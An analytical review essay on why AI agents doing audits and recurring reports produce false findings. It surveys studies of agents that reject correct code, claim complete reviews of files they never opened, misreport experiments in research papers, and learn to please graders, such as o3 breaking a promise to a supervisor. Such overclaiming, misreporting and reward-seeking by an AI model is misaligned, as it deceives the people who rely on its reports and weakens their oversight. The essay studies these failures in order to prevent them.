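Being able to run code did not stop an agent from rejecting correct programs either. Farrag gave 300 of the HumanEval programs to Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra with permission to execute code. It caught every buggy program but rejected 18% of the 143 correct ones, about twice the average of the six models on the same programs. It used commands in 171 reviews, all of which ended in rejection. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. A successful run of the fix shows that the fix works but gives no evidence that the original was broken. Codex ran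 the submitted program as written only once. The 18% is a rough figure because some of the rejected programs may have real defects, and the comparison with the six models mixes the effect of tools with that of a different model.

### Why most findings in a well-kept codebase may be false

A false alarm rate of 5.9% sounds tolerable. As with the rule-watching agent, how tolerable it is depends on how rare the real findings are. Suppose an agent reviews 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, using the explain-and-fix prompt. At Farrag's corrected rates, it rejects 5.9% of the 90 sound programs and 99.2% of the 10 faulty ones. The share of its findings that concern sound code is

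$$\frac{90 \times 0.059}{90 \times 0.059 + 10 \times 0.992} = \frac{5.3}{5.3 + 9.9} \approx 0.35$$

About a third of the findings are therefore false, even though the reviewer misses almost no faults. Asking for only a verdict would lower that share to about a quarter. The false share of explain-and-fix findings would be only 12% if 30 of the 100 programs were faulty, and 85% if just one were.

A recurring audit moves toward the bad end of that range. If the team repairs all the faulty programs after the first report and changes nothing else, the second audit has no faults left to find, but the agent still rejects about six programs at the same false-rejection rate. Many will be programs it rejected the first time. Farrag had second answers for 167 rejections of programs labeled correct, and only 28 of those answers were acceptances. Every finding in the second report would be false, and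 the team would already have investigated most of them.

These programs were short functions with written requirements. Real audits cover larger changes, whose requirements are often unwritten, so the false alarm rate could be quite different. A team can put its own rate into the formula, along with a realistic estimate of how many faults remain.

### Correct hardware designs that models reject

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) is a similar test on hardware designs. Engineers describe a chip's circuits in languages such as Verilog, and an overlooked bug can end up in the manufactured chip. Mahmud collected 114 pairs of modules, one correct and one buggy, and confirmed each label by simulating the circuit. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by code-writing models. Twelve models then judged the modules one at a time, checking each against its specification without running it.

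The 12 models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, while 11 of them missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. Together they raised 325 false alarms and missed 59 bugs. The highest rejection rates came from older models, GPT-4.1 at 59% and GPT-5.4 at 29%. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only 2%, far below its rate on Farrag's audited programs. Differences in prompts and labels probably explain part of that gap, but it is still a reason not to assume that a model's rate on one kind of code applies to another.

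Some of the mistaken rejections were based on misapplied Verilog rules, such as those on how many bits a result occupies. Others were based on invented requirements about timing or coding style, or on objections to legal features of a newer version of the language.

Some of the labels were wrong here too. Mahmud removed six pairs in which the "buggy" module was equivalent to the correct one and failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six had accounted for half of the apparent missed bugs. Only one of the remaining modules was misjudged by all 12 models, and its specification did not match the reference design. Agreement among reviewers is a good reason to recheck a label, but it isn't proof of a fault. In Agarwal's *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), ten reviewing agents endorsed a reported flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, but a single test then showed that the flaw did not exist.

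By default, each model wrote its verdict first and its reason second. Mahmud reversed the order and told the models to trace the logic step by step before deciding. Accuracy rose by 11 to 16 percentage points for three weaker models that normally answer briefly, mostly because they rejected fewer correct modules. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by about 8 points on its own. The instruction to trace the logic did not help when the verdict still came first, since the models rarely reversed a verdict they had already written.

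This fits Jin and Chen's result, because their prompts also asked for the verdict before the explanation. An explanation written after the verdict can justify a rejection but can't prevent it. The practical change for an audit agent is to write out the evidence before labeling anything a finding. Models that already reason at length before answering gained little from this order.

Asking the same model several times and taking a majority vote didn't help. Mahmud drew five answers per module from each of three models, and each model's five answers all agreed for 93% to 94% of the modules, so the vote repeated the mistakes.

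### Curl's bug bounty, a case of payment per finding

None of these experiments paid anyone for finding a fault, but the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, did so from April 2019 to January 2026. Anyone who reported a security vulnerability in curl could earn a reward if the maintainers confirmed it. The rewards totaled more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

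In the bounty's earlier years, the maintainers confirmed more than 15% of the reports they received. From 2025 they confirmed fewer than 5%. Agarwal attributes the fall to AI-generated submissions. The bounty never paid for false reports, but language models had made plausible reports almost effortless to produce, so even a slim chance of a reward could make one worth sending. The maintainers then had to spend time disproving the false ones.

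Curl's maintainers stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. They wrote in their notice that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems'" (quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*). By April, the share of reports that were confirmed was back to about 15% or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, which summarizes a post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although every recent report had involved AI to some extent.

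The end of the bounty can't be credited with all of this, because the models were improving at the same time. Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same rise in quality. The bounty alone had not caused the flood of reports either, since Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports and saw no comparable increase in volume. The case still shows how payment per finding can attract invented findings when they are easy to produce. But people chose to submit those reports, so the case doesn't show what an agent does when left to itself.

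Two later scans of curl come closer to that, since there was no bounty and an AI system chose what to report. In May 2026, Stenberg received a report produced with Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed with one (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*). They judged another to be an ordinary bug and the other three to be false positives, which described limitations that curl's documentation already covered.

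The second scan came from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for checking important open-source projects. In November it reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers judged that 5 were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs and 1 was completely wrong (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The change suggested in the completely wrong report would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

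Four of the scanner's 45 findings (9%) were false, and 80% were real bugs mislabeled as vulnerabilities. About 43% of the other reports that curl received in 2026 had the same labeling problem. The comparison is a little unfair to the scanner, because the maintainers had recently raised their bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. The scanner had also rated 44 of its 45 findings as low severity, so the dispute was mostly about the threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, which an operator can at least write down.

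Both inflated and real findings take time to sort out. To handle the volume, the maintainers made all low- and medium-severity reports public in October so that outsiders could help assess them. By mid-November they had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, as Stenberg reported in the newsletter *Daniel's week* (November 14, 2026). Stenberg had joined the scanning program because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in curl. After the 45 reports, Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial. Leaving would spare the maintainers much of this sorting, but they might miss the next serious flaw.

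## Reports that claim checks the agent did not make

Maintainers of curl can check a scanner's bug report by looking at the code it identifies, but a "no change" report gives readers nothing specific to look at. Often the only evidence that the agent searched is its own account. *Overclaiming* means reporting work that the agent's record shows it did not do, such as claiming to have read a file it never opened.

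### How often agents claim to have read everything

The most direct measurement comes from OverclaimBench, the set of tests introduced in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. The researchers gave agents five review jobs:

- audit the security of a billing service (100 files)
- review the configuration of a company's infrastructure (100 files)
- decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files)
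- check a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- turn a software team's backlog into a work plan (519 files)

Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. Every job was feasible, unlike in experiments that break an agent's tools to see whether it makes up the missing values. For the eight commercial models, each job's files fitted within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so lack of room doesn't explain why they skipped files. The prompts asked the agents to describe how they had scoped their reviews.

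For each run, the researchers used the agent's tool calls, not its own account, to build a *coverage record*, a log of which files the agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if a tool returned even one line unique to it. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the record with the agent's final report.

Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in about 53% of the incomplete runs and did not mention the unopened files in 28%.

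| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and disclosed it | 152 | 76.8% |

These counts show that an agent's claim to have reviewed everything is weak evidence that it did. Even if every agent that opened all the files made this claim, only 366 of the 775 claims (47%) would have been true. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

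In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but wrote that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports were misleading without containing a false statement. For example, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had opened only 136 of them. An agent can compile a file without seeing its contents.

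Every model misled its reader in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim of completeness, but it did not mention the gap in 66% of its incomplete runs. Some reports on the same jobs were honest. In one, Opus 5 listed which proofs it had read line by line and wrote that 113 unread proofs were "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

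### What unopened files do to the findings

Before the runs, the researchers planted one to four defects in each job's files and recorded the lines an agent would need to read to find each one. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, 1.8 times the share missed by agents that opened every file.

The difference comes from whether the agent had read the relevant lines. It reported the defect 83.2% of the time when all of them had reached it, compared with 1.8% when they had not. At those rates, the rule-watching agent, with its 12 real changes a year, would catch about 10 if it always read the relevant page and about 8 if it skipped the page one week in five. If it skipped those weeks but claimed full coverage every week, its reader couldn't tell which "no change" reports to doubt.

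Agents that disclosed a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of those runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot. The 58.2% and 32.4% in the main comparison also come from different mixes of jobs, so some of the difference may reflect which jobs agents tended to finish.

Even among runs that opened every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model one proof with a faulty step and asked whether the proof was sound. The runs that approved it had restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form, and some claimed to have checked the argument line by line. An agent that rereads the same regulation every week might likewise summarize the wording it expects and miss an amended clause, although nobody has tested this.

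The rates can't be applied directly to scheduled reports. The researchers used large collections of files, nested folders and scattered evidence, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also designed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They warn against generalizing from five such jobs to all work by agents. The tests are much closer to the work of an agent that monitors 200 sources than to that of an agent that reads three web pages a week, which may seldom skip one.

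### What subagents changed

An operator might try to fix incomplete coverage by dividing the work. Many agents can start *subagents*, separate copies that each take part of a job and report back to the lead agent. In a second experiment, the researchers ran six of the models on the same jobs, 600 times with subagents required and 600 times with them prohibited.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
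|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that skipped at least one file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Of those, share with a misleading report | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Subagents made the reviews better. They also reduced the number of misleading reports from about 276 to 183, because far fewer runs had a gap. But when a gap remained, agents almost never disclosed it in the report. The number of runs in which they did fell from about 66 to 12.

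The experiment doesn't show why, but a lead agent that sees only its subagents' summaries may not know that one of them skipped a file. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", as *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* notes. Whatever the reason, someone who splits a weekly search among subagents should expect fewer gaps but less warning about those that remain. A coverage record for such a search has to include the subagents' tool calls.

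### Research papers that do not match the work behind them

An agent writing a research report makes dozens of claims about its own work, including how many experiments it ran, with which settings, and what each one produced, whereas in a file review it mainly claims to have read the files. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested such claims on 15 open scientific problems. Scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, each proposed an unpublished follow-up to their own work and listed what a good paper would have to show. Nine agents wrote a paper on each problem, with no time limit.

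A judge running GPT-6-Astra compared all 135 papers with the agents' code and logs, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Only two papers presented hard-coded values as computed results.

A paper failed if it failed even one item, so the count of 114 failed papers makes the problem look worse than it was. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the judgments and counted 469 failures among 2,376 integrity items, or about 20%. Some failures were small. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions of an experiment that the agent had run nine times.

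The verdicts also depend on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6-Astra had passed 6. A more lenient judge would probably have failed fewer than 114 papers.

Newer models did better. GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and the four other agents passed on none. GPT-6-Astra judged its own papers, but the Claude judge also found the fewest integrity failures in papers by OpenAI's agents, so favoritism is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

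An agent can sincerely report full coverage and be wrong. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings each, but its launch script included only one setting for each. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but took the list of experiments from the launch script instead of the original plan. The program reported "41/41" complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 runs by hand and found overly lenient self-checking of some kind in 58.

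A monitoring agent would make the same mistake if it compared the pages it had opened with a list it had compiled while opening them. Its measured coverage would be 100% every week. The list of required sources has to exist before the run, and the agent shouldn't be able to shorten it.

A reader can't find most of these problems in the finished report. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated judges with human experts on 50 research runs. A judge that read the transcript once found 64% of the failures the experts had identified, while one that could also inspect the code, logs and data found 81%. The second judge also followed a more detailed procedure, so file access may not explain the whole difference.

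### Numbers from the wrong place

An agent may have invented an unsupported number in a report or copied a real one from the wrong place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to find out which is more common. They took 256 numbers from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions and looked in the agents' files for the result each number was supposed to describe. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the rest, 158 matched the right result and 53 did not. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had approved, so 53 out of 211 is not an error rate.

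Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, measure or run. One agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but its files recorded that score for the older method the new one was meant to beat. Other agents reported a standard deviation as an average, or the result of one run as the average of several. The researchers conclude that agents usually misattribute numbers rather than invent them.

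The researchers' own data make that conclusion doubtful. The agents' files hold so many numbers that almost any value will turn up somewhere. When the researchers changed the final digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered numbers also appeared in the files. Invented numbers would therefore have matched at about the 89% rate the researchers observed. Some examples look like copying errors, including the score of 0.9992. Others could be coincidences, such as a reported multiplier of 1.57 whose only match was a time of 1.57 seconds in a log. Agents probably do misattribute numbers, but the study can't establish that they do so more often than they invent them.

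Finding a number in the agent's files is almost no evidence that the report uses it correctly. A simple search of the files accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. The researchers' checker also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on the recorded result. Of the 85 numbers it approved, 78 were correct. But it approved only about a quarter of all numbers, and most of the rest were also correct. A missing approval is therefore a reason to check the number but isn't evidence that it is wrong.

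Misattribution could easily produce false news in a recurring report, because the files hold the same quantities for many periods. If an agent compares this week's sales with a figure from the wrong region or month, it will find a change that did not happen, even though both numbers are in the database.

### Agents that gave up their good news

Agents don't always favor the more exciting result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors for experiments. The original authors graded the agent's two papers and rejected both.

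In the first case, an agent studying the personas that language models adopt planned to lead with the claim that traits trained into a model carry over to untrained behavior. It dropped the claim after an early test found no such effect. It then adopted a different headline claim, but that claim failed when the agent later gave a rival method the same training budget as its own.

In the second case, the agent had to design a method for detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. Every method it tried failed, so it wrote a paper about the failure. When a later experiment seemed to reverse that finding, the agent checked the statistics instead of publishing a positive result, and found an error.

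Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no significant sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more compelling. In a survey beforehand, 7 of 11 collaborators had expected the agent to cherry-pick. When the researchers repeated the second case with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent also reported a negative finding.

Subagents misreported or made up results five times in these runs, and the lead agent caught each error before the final draft. The researchers had told the lead agent to double-check its subagents' work, an instruction the OverclaimBench prompts did not include. The instruction may well have helped, but the tasks differed too much for the comparison to prove it.

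The same model, Opus 4.8, failed the integrity check on all 15 of its *Into the Unknown* papers. The two results are compatible because Kirgis and colleagues looked for dishonesty in favor of a better story, while Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch between a paper and the work behind it. The *Into the Unknown* judge flagged misleading comparisons or conclusions in only 3 of Opus 4.8's papers, but it found a mismatch between text and code in all 15. An agent can be willing to report a disappointing result and still describe its own work inaccurately. In a "no change" report, inaccurate descriptions of the work are a more serious problem than dishonesty in favor of a better story.

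The two cases are also limited evidence about quiet periods, because neither agent had to choose between inventing news and delivering an almost empty page. Both had to deliver a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing. The researchers suggest this may have pushed the second agent toward a negative-results paper, which still reports a finding.

The second agent reported its experiments honestly, but its conclusion also went beyond the evidence. After a handful of detection methods failed, it argued that no method of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

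## Why training and grading favour reports with news

Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to deliver a paper. An agent that writes a weekly report can instead deliver an almost empty page, and the main hypothesis about manufactured novelty is that training pushes it to fill that page. The hypothesis has four steps:

1. The grader sees the report but not the search behind it.
2. A careful search of a quiet week and no search at all can both produce the report "no change". The grader can't tell them apart, so it marks both down.
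3. A report with findings looks like the product of more work and scores higher.
4. Training makes high-scoring behavior more common, so the agent reports findings more often, including in weeks that had none.

The same can happen without training if an operator tries several agents or prompts and keeps the one whose reports readers rate highest. No one has shown that any of this happens with recurring reports. Researchers have tested the individual steps, mostly on other tasks and sometimes on old models.

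### When padding pays

Padding a report means filling a quiet period with manufactured novelty. Suppose a report with news earns a score of $h$ if the grader accepts it, and a plain no-change report earns $q$. The grader catches padding with probability $d$ and then imposes a penalty of $L$. Padding earns more than honesty, on average, when

$$(1-d)\,h - d\,L > q, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad d < \frac{h-q}{h+L}$$

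With $h = 1$, $q = 0.4$ and $L = 1$, padding scores better on average than honest reporting as long as the grader catches fewer than 30% of padded reports. If the grader catches only one in ten, an agent that pads all 40 quiet weeks of the rule-watching job has an expected total of 32 points for those weeks, compared with 16 for an honest agent. The agent doesn't have to work this out, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

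A grader with no preference for news may still give "no change" reports low scores, because it can't tell which ones followed a full search. Suppose it would give 1 to a no-change report if it knew the agent had searched fully, and 0 if it knew the agent hadn't looked. If it estimates that 40% of these reports follow a full search, it gives each one 0.4. An agent that opened every page then gets the same score as one that opened none, so this grader also gives agents no reason to search.

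Inflating a real event is probably worthwhile more often than inventing one. A reviewer who checks an inflated finding will see that something did happen, so the penalty is likely to be smaller. Inflation is probably also detected less often. If an inflated finding earns 0.8 when missed and loses 0.2 when caught, inflating is worthwhile at any detection rate below 40%. Curl's bug bounty was a more extreme case, with both $L$ and $q$ close to zero.

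### Graders who cannot see the sources

Developers often train models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the original model toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what this training produces when people see only part of what the agent did.

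One of the paper's examples closely resembles a quiet week. An agent has to install two software packages, Python and NumPy, and the grader sees only a log. By default, the log records only errors, so an empty log can mean either that NumPy installed successfully or that the agent skipped it. The agent can use a verbose setting instead, but this fills the log with details that the grader would rather not read.

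If the grader marks down empty logs, training favors the verbose setting, because that is the only way to get full credit for the work. If the grader accepts empty logs, training favors skipping the installation, which produces the same empty log with no risk of an error message. In both cases, training works against the intended behavior, which is to install NumPy and leave the log empty.

Lang and colleagues call the verbose strategy *overjustification*, in which the agent does the job worse in order to make its good work visible. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent makes its work look better than it is, for example by hiding error messages. They proved that when training for such a grader produces an agent that isn't truly the best one, it must show at least one of these behaviours. A weekly report full of true but trivial items resembles overjustification, and one with an invented change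 resembles deceptive inflation.

The proof assumes unlimited feedback and a grader who doesn't know how the agent usually behaves. A grader who knew exactly how often the agent padded its reports could discount them correctly. The proof also doesn't cover agents that describe their own results. The agent in the example can hide a log entry but can't write a false one, whereas a reporting agent writes the whole report.

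Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong outputs more convincing to people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Both models are now long out of date. The second model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

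After training, people's approval rate rose by 14 percentage points for programs and 6 to 9 points for answers, but correctness barely improved. The share of wrong programs that people approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with a reward model built on general preferences, and from 41.0% to 65.1% with one built for the task. For programs, the detection rate $d$ in the padding condition therefore fell from 70% to 52%, which shows that training can lower the detection rate as well as be affected by it.

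The results for the story questions are in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story. Under those conditions, a model can learn to give convincing answers but can hardly learn to give correct ones. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave it and the reward model the full stories, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

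The critics' check covered one of the three settings and did not include human evaluators. In the programming setting, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. However, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of their critique, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect in that setting. In a reply on the same page, Wen's team says it deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long source.

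The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It weakens the hypothesis about recurring reports less, because a grader who reads the weekly summary without opening the regulators' websites is in much the same position as a reward model that never saw the story. But hiding the story was not enough to reproduce the original result. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reintroduced the cuts that hid the story and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall.

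### What model judges prefer

When a language model does the grading, its preferences, including any preference for length, determine how far $h$ exceeds $q$. *Judging the Judges* (2026) paired answers with longer versions that were no better. Three judges preferred the longer version, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44 (zero means no preference), while the fourth, Claude, slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). When a truncated answer had lost something important, all four usually chose the complete version (88% to 100% of cases). A judge can therefore prefer longer answers and still be able to judge quality.

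A preference for informative answers could matter more. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models judging answers about an image favored the more informative answer, even when it was wrong. The judges were over 65% accurate when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of cases, but only slightly better than guessing when it was misleading in half. In a quiet week, the more informative report is always misleading, because any report with news contains more information than "no change" and is wrong.

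*Style over Substance?* (2026) found that models reviewing research papers preferred versions rewritten in more confident language with the same scientific content. The rewriting frequently changed a rejection into an acceptance or the reverse. A grader with this bias wouldn't necessarily favour news, because a flat "no change" also sounds confident, but it would penalise a more useful report that says nothing changed on two regulators' sites and the third site did not load.

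Padding also makes a report longer, which could make errors harder to catch. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four strong judges on six datasets. Their accuracy generally fell as outputs got longer on three datasets, but some judges did better with longer outputs on another. Whether padding lowers $d$ probably depends on the kind of report.

These experiments support the third step of the hypothesis only indirectly. No known study has tested whether model judges score a report with news or positive results higher than an equally careful report of no change. Such a test would need only pairs of reports about the same quiet weeks and a few judges.

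### Whether agents act on what graders want

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes the fourth step in general terms, saying that models may learn to "'trick' fallible graders" because successful attempts earn a high reward. It adds that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't, but it doesn't show that o3's graders caused these claims.

One comparison gives some evidence that rewards matter. When OpenAI disabled the models' browsing tools or made them return errors, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time, and its successor, gpt-5-thinking, did so 11% of the time. OpenAI had trained the successor on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. The two models differ in other ways, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the reward.

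Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues published a more direct test in July 2026, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they measured it by changing those beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

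The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that required a certain editing tool, but the agent had to promise a supervisor not to use it. They did this with an early and a late version of o3, saved during training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
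| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. The large change came when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. On a second task, which tempted the agent to falsify regulatory reports, the late version's behaviour again depended far more than the early version's on what it believed about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues also planted beliefs about harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, to test whether later versions of the model might simply absorb new documents better. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader when the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Its behavior changed much less when the conflict was between two of the others, such as users and EU law. Better absorption should have affected its behavior in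 both kinds of conflict.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, and OpenAI did not release them. Højmark and colleagues cite a similar finding from Anthropic, that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their output to it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* connects such results to agents that present incomplete reviews as complete, and cites Greenblatt's (2026) description of agents that optimize for "apparent success".

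A scheduled report, however, usually has no grader. Whether the behavior carries over may depend on whether training has instilled a fixed habit, which persists even when it is no longer rewarded, or flexible pursuit of a score, which adapts to the situation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist drew this distinction in an August 2026 essay, according to MINT Research's *Models may reserve adaptive reward seeking for graded contexts*, and proposed that only tasks that look graded trigger the flexible kind. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to expose hidden tests during an evaluation by the research organization METR, but in nostalgebraist's experience it does routine software work without looking for a grader.

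If agents pad out of habit, padding should appear in any weekly report. If they adapt their behaviour to pursue a score, it should appear mainly when the instructions resemble a test, for instance by including a scoring rubric. The essay includes no experiment on this. A first test could compare agents' reports on the same quiet weeks with and without a rubric in the prompt.

### Explanations that need no reward for news

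An agent can report false news even if nobody ever rewarded it for doing so. The simplest reason is error, as when Wu's assistant reported error messages as a platform crisis or Rewolinski and colleagues' agent misread its own p-values. To tell error from a trained tendency, researchers could give a fresh copy of the agent the claimed finding and its source, and ask only whether the source supports the finding. If the fresh copy also accepts the finding, the model probably can't read the source correctly. If it rejects the finding, the model could read the source correctly, but something about the reporting task kept it from doing so.

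A test could also make "no change" the successful answer. Suppose a company may ship a product only in weeks when the rules have not changed, and it asks the agent to confirm this each Monday. If the agent's false alarms come only from misreading, they should be about as common here as when it is asked to report news. If the agent has learned to deliver what looks like success, it should raise fewer false alarms and miss more real changes.

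A subtler possibility is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent learns a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues give the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right. A reporting agent might similarly learn that reports always contain findings if every training task contained something to find. This could happen even with an accurate grader that would have rewarded an honest "no change", because no training task called for that answer.

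Separating this from the reward hypothesis would take four training runs, followed by a test of each agent on quiet weeks.

| | Grader sees only the report | Grader also checks the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Some training tasks are quiet | Reward hypothesis predicts padding | Neither predicts padding |
| Every training task contains news | Both predict padding | Goal misgeneralization predicts padding |

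The method of Højmark and colleagues would take fewer resources because it starts from an existing agent. One copy would learn from invented documents that graders reward reports with findings, while operators want a plain "no change" in quiet weeks. Another copy would learn the reverse. The documents have to cover both graders and operators, since an agent that reads only about graders may infer that operators want the same thing. A much higher false alarm rate in the first copy would be strong evidence of reward-seeking. But equal rates would not rule out the reward hypothesis, because a fixed habit could persist after the agent's beliefs change.

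The report's template may also be responsible. If it has three bullet points under "highlights", an agent may produce three highlights even when there are fewer to report. Researchers could test this by having the same agent report on the same quiet week with zero, one, three and five slots. If the number of false findings rises with the number of slots and drops to zero without them, the template explains the padding. The reward hypothesis predicts that some false findings will remain even without slots.

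A prompt such as "list this week's key developments" implies that there were some. This explanation has the best evidence so far, because researchers have changed the wording while keeping the models the same. For example, models raised more false alarms with Farrag's explain-and-fix prompt than with the verdict-only one, although the explain-and-fix prompt did not state that the program had a fault. A similar test for weekly reports would compare "list this week's key developments" with "did anything change that meets the threshold?" on the same quiet weeks. If the reward hypothesis is right, some padding should appear even with the neutral question.

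The effects of wording and training may also interact. Testing both prompts on an early and a late version of the same model would show whether a presupposing prompt produces more padding as training progresses. OpenAI asked models about images it had removed, so every question presupposed something that wasn't there. o3 answered deceptively 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%, which suggests that training affects how models respond to false presuppositions.

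## Setting up the report so that "no change" is a valid answer

The operator of a reporting agent usually can't retrain the model, but can change the prompt, the template and the programs around it. For the rule-watching agent, the setup has five steps:

1. Write down what counts as a change and how large it must be.
2. Keep a list of past findings, and have a program compare old and new pages before the agent writes.
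3. Give the agent separate outcomes for "change found", "looked and found none", "source could not be read" and "work incomplete".
4. Require a status for every source.
5. Remove quotas, minimum lengths and headings that demand findings.

No known study has tested all five together on a recurring report. The best evidence, from an experiment on failing tools, supports giving the agent an explicit way to report a failure.

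### Write down what counts as a change

OpenAI's *Automations*, the guide to scheduled tasks in its Codex agent, recommends that the prompt for a repeated check explain how to decide whether there is anything important to report. "Important" alone is too vague for the rule-watching agent. The prompt could tell it to report only published rules or official guidance that change what the company must do or the deadline for doing it. Speeches, press releases and corrected typos would not qualify.

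The operator also has to settle the awkward cases in advance. A proposed rule changes nothing yet, but the company may want months of warning. A rule published in March may take effect in June, and the operator has to decide whether the agent should report it once or twice. One reasonable choice is to report it in March and send a reminder, labeled as such, in June. Without written answers, the agent and its readers can apply different definitions of news even when every fact is right, as happened when 36 ordinary bugs were reported to curl's maintainers as vulnerabilities.

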